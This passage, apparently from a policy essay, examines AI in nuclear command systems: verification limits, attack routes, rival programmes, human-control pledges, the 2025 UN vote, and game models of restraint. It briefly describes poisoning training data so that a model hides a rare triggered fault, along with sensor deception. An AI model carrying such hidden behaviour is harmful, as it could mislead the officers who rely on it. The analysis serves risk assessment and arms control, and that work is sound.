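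These projects examined the machine code that the processor runs. Leip (2026) did the same in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, for a program on the type of processor found in most PCs. Working at this level avoids the need to trust the compiler, which turns source code into machine code. It might also help with old military software whose source code has been lost, though someone would first have to write an accurate mathematical model of the old processor.

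### What a proof would guarantee in a command network

The table applies these results to a program that handles messages.

| Possible failure | Could a proof rule it out? |
|---|---|
| A malformed message crashes the program | Yes, if the computer behaves as the model assumes |
| The program accepts a forged message | Yes, if the encryption holds and the keys stay secret |
| The program sends a message to the wrong crew | Yes, if someone has correctly specified who should receive it |
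| An officer writes the wrong message | No |
| Someone has tampered with the processor | No |
| An enemy jams or destroys the link | No |

Somebody also has to choose the right property to prove. A program that threw away every message could still be proved never to crash. The routing software in the earlier example could be proved to always connect as many people as possible, and it would still leave out the officer.

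A proof can also describe the wrong program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a system that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. It passed every check but had little to do with the real code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the software. Proofs about machine code largely avoid this problem, but they still depend on an accurate description of the processor and operating system.

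Faults can also lie outside the part of a program that has been proved correct. The programmer kirancodes tested a verified file-compression program and found a memory error in the supporting software it runs on (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*).

Formal verification can make the software around an AI model more trustworthy, but it would not show that a neural network recognises missiles correctly. Nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of how a missile launch looks to a sensor, so there is no precise property to prove.

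### New ways in

Hays warns that adding AI gives attackers more parts of NC3 to target, including the training data. An attacker who corrupts some of the examples might train a program to overlook one particular thing but otherwise behave normally. If only one in every 100,000 ordinary inputs triggers the fault, a test on 10,000 random inputs would have about a 90% chance of missing it. Hays adds that the danger extends to data shared with allies, which American commanders may be less able to check.

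*Sensor deception* changes the data a program receives, not the program itself. An attacker could disguise a real object so that a classifier mislabels it, or create signals that resemble an attack. Militaries have used decoys for centuries, but a disguise designed for a classifier may not fool a person, so crews who can see the original data have some protection. A second kind of sensor also helps, provided that the same model doesn't interpret both. The deception could come from a third party that wants to provoke a war between two other countries.

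Suppliers are another weakness because a modern AI system depends on chips, open-source libraries, a trained model and regular updates, often from different companies. A single compromised update could reach the main system and its backup on the same day. Machine-checked proofs can help verify the libraries, but they can't yet show whether a large model contains hidden behaviour.

AI also speeds up attacks on ordinary software. In an experiment that Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes, Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 181 working attacks. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects, 6,202 of them potentially serious (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*).

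Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws first, but they also have to repair them, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Anthropic says on its disclosure dashboard that it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws to the software's maintainers because it lacks the capacity. Repairs may take even longer in nuclear command, where staff have to test each change before relying on it.

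### Would abstaining be safer?

A command that avoided AI would still face attackers who used it. Whether abstaining helps depends on where the AI would run.

AI that looks for flaws or writes proofs can work on a separate copy of the software, where it has no control over the live network. Engineers can check each flaw or proof before they change anything. Refusing this help would leave flaws in place for an enemy to find. One risk is that the AI could leak the nuclear software it reads, so the command would have to run it on isolated computers. The case for using AI this way is still strong, and stronger than it was before 2026.

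AI that reroutes calls or disconnects computers during an attack becomes part of the system that the enemy is trying to fool. It may still be worth having if attacks move too fast for people to respond. A command should compare it with simpler protections, such as spare links, fixed routing rules and software with fewer functions to attack. If these work nearly as well, doing without live AI would be safer, even when the attacker uses AI.

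### Does age protect old systems?

Until 2019, one of the networks that carried messages to American nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks. Equipment this old is safer in some ways, because a computer with no outside connection is hard to reach and few attackers have such an old machine to practise on. Hays notes that the move from analogue to digital equipment creates cybersecurity and supply-chain problems that the older systems had in a different form or not at all.

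Isolation protects older nuclear systems more than their age does. Tom's Hardware reports that the AI model Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including some that had gone unpatched for decades. Long use without trouble is therefore weak evidence that software has no serious flaws, though finding flaws in widely available programs doesn't show that AI could break into an isolated nuclear computer. AI may also help an attacker who steals a copy of obscure software to understand it.

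The systems are not completely isolated either, because people bring in spare parts, updates and data. The training tape that caused the false alarm of November 1979 was loaded into the warning computer by hand. Old systems also become harder to maintain as parts run out and the people who understand them retire.

The most dangerous time may be during modernisation, when engineers connect an old computer to a new network, because the old software keeps its flaws but loses the isolation that made them hard to exploit. The safest approach would be to examine that software with AI before connecting it, and to allow data to flow only in the direction the job requires.

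## Rivals' programmes and agreed limits

Much of the case for using AI in nuclear command depends on the claim that rivals will adopt it whatever the United States does. There is some evidence, mostly indirect, that they are adopting it. It is harder to tell whether American restraint would change their plans, and the answer probably differs from one use of AI to another.

### What is known about other countries

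Two studies compared national programmes in 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. Wehsener and colleagues looked at China, Russia, France and Britain. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, brought together experts from those four countries and the United States, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). All five saw value in AI for early detection of threats and for decision support. But Saltini found little public information about nuclear uses of AI outside the United States.

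The table separates what governments have said from what outsiders report or guess.

| Country | Official statements | Reported research and equipment | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Commercial satellites with AI chips on board; military work on mining satellite data and guiding missiles | The military will put AI into early warning |
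| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in nuclear weapons | An automated system for managing nuclear forces; AI data analysis, mainly for early warning | Perimeter probably uses AI-driven software; neural networks might help radio links resist jamming |
| Britain and France | Humans will stay involved in informing and executing nuclear decisions | AI is central to both countries' defence strategies, but little is public about nuclear uses | Both want AI for warning and decision support |
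| India and Pakistan | Neither supported a UN resolution on the subject; Pakistan said that it overlooked differences between states | Very little is public | Short missile flight times give both a reason to want faster warning |

The evidence on China depends on several inferences. Chinese companies have launched satellites that process data on board, and Wehsener and colleagues think the technology could pass into military early warning. That is possible, but processing data on a commercial satellite doesn't show that the data reach a nuclear command post. Their argument about motive is stronger, and the concerns they cite would remain even if the United States gave up AI. China's military has worried about an undetected attack since the country's split with the Soviet Union around 1960. China also promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its forces have to survive an attack before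 they can retaliate.

The Russian evidence has a different weakness. Wehsener and colleagues think Perimeter, the "dead hand" described earlier, probably relies on AI-driven software to combine sensor readings. Because Perimeter dates from the Soviet era, that software could easily consist of hand-written rules. Wehsener and colleagues also count Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, as an example of AI in Russia's nuclear forces. Poseidon uses its autonomy to steer after launch, so it isn't evidence of how Russia assesses a warning.

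Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France keeps most of its weapons there. Neither has silo-based missiles that an attack could destroy before launch, so both should feel less pressure than the United States to speed up warning. India and Pakistan are neighbours with far less warning time, so they might gain more from AI but also suffer more from its mistakes.

Some motives for adopting AI do depend on what rivals do. Saltini warns that the fear of falling behind a rival could push nuclear states to adopt AI before anyone has verified that it is reliable. American restraint might ease that fear if rivals believed it was real. The claim that others will go ahead whatever the United States does is therefore plausible for China's early warning, but much less certain for uses that states adopt mainly to keep up.

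### What states have promised

Governments have made several promises about human control, and the differences in wording matter.

| Date | Commitment | What humans are to control | Does it reach support uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Joint American, British and French statement | All actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Yes |
| November 2024 | Understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
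| December 2024 | Section 1638 of the US defence law for fiscal year 2025 | "Positive human actions" in executing a president's decision | Not warning or advice |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, which is not binding | The whole of NC3 | Yes |
| 2026 | American report to the NPT review conference | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes |
| May 2026 | Russian report to the same conference | "The field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
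| November 2026 | Spoken understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi, by the American account | Military decisions made with AI | Perhaps, but no written statement contains it |

"Informing" is the most important word here, because it covers the warnings and briefings that reach a president. American officials once tried to get more countries to adopt the phrase. Kimball notes that it was in the first draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI, which other countries could join, but not in the published version. Biden and Xi affirmed only human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". If a Chinese or American president ordered a strike because of an AI system's false warning, neither country would have broken that understanding.

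Even the broad wording does not rule out any particular use of AI. A government could use AI in its sensors, intelligence and briefings, keep an officer at every step, and still honour all these promises. None of them specifies how much time the officer must have or how well the officer must understand the software. Saltini found that the five governments agree on keeping humans in the loop, but could not establish how far they mean the same thing by it. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into working safeguards.

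### The UN vote

Mexico led the drafting of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution in which member states demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. They also urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that command systems that use AI will stay under human control and oversight, and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons. Both the demand and the requested policies therefore cover support uses inside NC3, but they specifically rule out only a machine starting a launch decision on its own.

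The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six nuclear-armed states voted against. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, list Argentina and Burundi as the only other opponents in committee.

The opponents gave different reasons. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also for Britain and the United States, objected that the text did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeated the three countries' pledge on "informing and executing". RSIS reports that Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan, which abstained, complained that the text left out risks from AI outside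 NC3.

The Western objection has some basis. The resolution mentions AI's potential for verifying disarmament but not its possible benefits for warning or weapons safety. Several countries without nuclear weapons agreed in part. *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (United Nations, 2025) records that Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war and what human control requires in practice. Egypt also voted in favour, but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original ambition and that the nuclear states had still not supported the text.

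Yet the resolution's central demand is close to what Britain, France and the United States already promise. Their vote may have had more to do with who sets the rules. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before. The American delegation said in its statement that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Britain and France were not among the five countries that opposed the broader resolution or the five that abstained, so their objection was more specific to the nuclear text.

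### The talks of 2026

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and their 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Kimball says the five recognised nuclear states insisted on removing every passage that would commit them to begin disarmament negotiations. On AI, the conference produced only separate national reports. The American report promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing nuclear decisions. Russia described human involvement as "an immutable constant", a phrase that doesn't identify any step a person must perform.

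China and the United States made somewhat more progress with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

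The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that neither side's written statements contained this agreement. If Bessent described it accurately, it is broader than the 2024 understanding, because choosing which warnings to pass on is arguably a military decision. But the two sides could easily remember a spoken promise differently in a crisis, and officers in either country would have no text to put into their procedures.

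### When does it pay to hold back?

A simple game shows when a rival's choice should matter. Two states each decide whether to use AI for one support task. Four numbers, all invented, determine how well each does:

- the *benefit* to a state that uses AI, such as fewer errors;
- the *risk* that each user creates for both states, because a mistake by either could start a nuclear war;
- the *edge* a state gains if it alone uses AI;
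- the *loss* a state suffers if only its rival does.

If neither state uses AI, both get 0. If both use it, each gets the benefit minus twice the risk. If only one uses it, that state gets the benefit plus the edge, minus the risk, while its rival suffers the loss and the risk. The game is symmetric, so the table shows only one state's payoffs.

| Task | Benefit, risk, edge, loss | Only this state uses AI | Only its rival does | Both do | Best choice |
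|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting repairs | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Use AI, whatever the rival does |
| Tracking mobile launchers | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | −6 | −5 | Use AI, whatever the rival does |
| Combining warning data | 1, 3, 1, 3 | −1 | −6 | −5 | Do the same as the rival |
| Crisis advice | 1, 3, 1, 1 | −1 | −4 | −5 | Refrain, whatever the rival does |

Using AI for repairs requires no agreement, since both states gain and neither harms the other. Tracking launchers is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by using AI whatever the other does, yet both end up with a payoff of −5 instead of 0. Combining warning data has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual use. A state that broke mutual restraint would fall from 0 to −1, and one that gave up AI alone under mutual use would fall from −5 to −6.

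A state should refrain from using AI for crisis advice even if it knows that its rival will not. If Russian leaders came to rely on a chatbot that gave bad advice, the United States would be in more danger, but it could not reduce that danger by relying on a bad chatbot of its own. Even if rivals will use AI regardless, that justifies copying them only if the United States would lose something by going without.

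Officials and critics would classify the same tool differently. Someone who expects a warning program to prevent many errors and cause few would treat it much like repair software, while someone who expects the opposite would treat it like software that gives advice in a crisis. Much of the disagreement about arms control is therefore about how well AI works, and testing could settle part of it without negotiations.

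### What changes when nobody can inspect the software

Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a warning centre runs a neural network. This uncertainty matters most for tasks where a state wants to do the same as its rival. With the numbers for combining warning data, a state should refrain only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be refraining too. If the loss from being the only state without AI were 10 instead of 3, it would need to be more than 89% sure. Two governments that preferred mutual restraint could therefore both adopt AI because neither could rule out that the other already had.

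In a prisoner's dilemma, a state has reason to hold back only if it expects the other to respond to a breach. Suppose that the payoffs for tracking launchers recur every year, that each state values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, and that a discovered breach leads both to use AI permanently. Suppose also that a state that cheats gains 1 a year until it is discovered and loses 5 a year afterwards. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 2% a year. Defectors, leaked contracts and careless technical papers might make discovery at least that likely. But a false accusation would also end the agreement, and a government could hardly disprove one without showing its secret software.

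A state can also make restraint easier for itself by having survivable submarines and reliable older sensors. Its loss from being the only one without AI for combining warning data might then be 1 instead of 3. The numbers would match those for crisis advice, and refraining would be its best choice even if it knew nothing about the rival's software.

In practice, more than two countries are involved. India watches both Pakistan and China, and China watches both India and the United States. An Indian promise to Pakistan might therefore fail because of something China did.

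### Agreements that need little inspection

Wehsener and colleagues saw large obstacles to a full arms-control treaty on AI, partly because it was unclear whether a treaty should limit the technology or its uses. Specialists at a February 2026 meeting had similar doubts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' report *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). They thought a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material, might not suit AI, because private companies develop most AI and software is much easier to copy and hide than uranium. The report favours building norms and confidence gradually.

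*Exchanging definitions and test practices* would be an easy start. Each government could answer the same questions: which tasks it excludes from AI, who can overrule the software and how quickly, and what test result would make it switch a system off. The answers need not reveal any code. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts, which could compare the answers and ask about gaps. A government could lie, but its own officers and legislators could at least hold it to a published standard.

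Sharing test methods could also encourage rivals to use AI when both would be better off refraining. If better testing cut the risk from crisis advice from 3 to 1 in the game, each state would do best by using AI. Both would then score −1, which is better than −5 but worse than the 0 they had when both refrained. The exchange should therefore cover both how to make uses of AI safer and which uses to avoid.

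*An incident hotline* would help most when there is time to talk. In the spring of 2026, when American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, a call between the two governments might have exposed the error sooner. A hotline might also help if an automatic missile defence fired interceptors that looked like an attack. During a suspected nuclear attack, however, a message that the warning is only a software fault would be hard to trust, because an attacker would send the same message. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on what evidence should come with it, such as the time and place of every interceptor launch, which the other side's satellites could check. The channel announced in September could serve this purpose if both governments connect it to the people who run their warning systems.

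*Parallel fail-safe reviews* require even less trust. Each country would review its own nuclear command and tell the others that it had done so. It would benefit from fixing the faults it found even if its rival's review were a sham. The main weakness is that a secret review would not reassure other countries. Governments could publish the questions they asked and a few general lessons but keep the faults secret.

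*A promise not to attack command systems by cyber means* would address a danger that AI is making worse. It would also be easier to check than promises about a state's own software, because evidence of a breach would be on the victim's computers. But it faces two serious difficulties. First, a discovered intrusion may not reveal its purpose, because an intruder who only wants to read messages uses much the same methods as one who plans to block them. Second, many command systems also serve conventional forces, which makes them tempting targets in a conventional war. Kimball warns that an attack on a conventional network could look like an attack on the nuclear forces that share it. The promise would be more believable if states separated the most important nuclear links and agreed not to spy on or sabotage them.

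Saltini proposes a more ambitious step, quickly adopting a moratorium on putting high-risk models, such as large language models, into nuclear command. No one could properly inspect compliance. But the moratorium might hold without inspection for tasks like crisis advice, where a state does better to refrain anyway. It would help by assuring nervous officials that refraining is normal and that they aren't falling behind. It would be much less likely to hold for tasks like tracking launchers.

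### Would limits bind only the compliant?

The main objection to all such limits is that they would restrain only countries that keep their word. American military programmes are exposed to public budgets, congressional hearings and press leaks, so a breach by the United States would probably come out, while one by Russia or China might stay secret for years. In that case, an American commander would give up a useful tool and get nothing in return. The recent record of arms control strengthens the objection. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in early 2026.

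The objection is strong where going without AI would be a serious disadvantage and cheating would be hard to detect, as in hunting for mobile launchers or defending networks against AI-aided attack. A ban on defensive AI would be especially unwise, because an attacker who ignored it would gain a large advantage.

The argument for abandoning limits because rivals may cheat is much weaker for the uses that worry critics most. If AI can't yet give a leader reliable advice in a crisis, a country that doesn't use it for that loses little when a rival cheats. The cheating still puts everyone at risk, but abandoning the limit in response would only add a second source of error. Rival leaders also have selfish reasons to comply, because a system that misleads them about an attack threatens their own survival.

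The countries do not divide neatly into those that accept limits and those that evade them. The United States, Britain and France voted against the UN resolution alongside Russia and North Korea. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition also weakened an agreement on autonomous weapons that November, leaving open whether future rules would be legally binding. Kimball considers national policies inadequate because they can change, and wants binding rules. Binding rules look unlikely soon, so the most realistic limits are those each country would have reason to keep even if it suspected the others of cheating.
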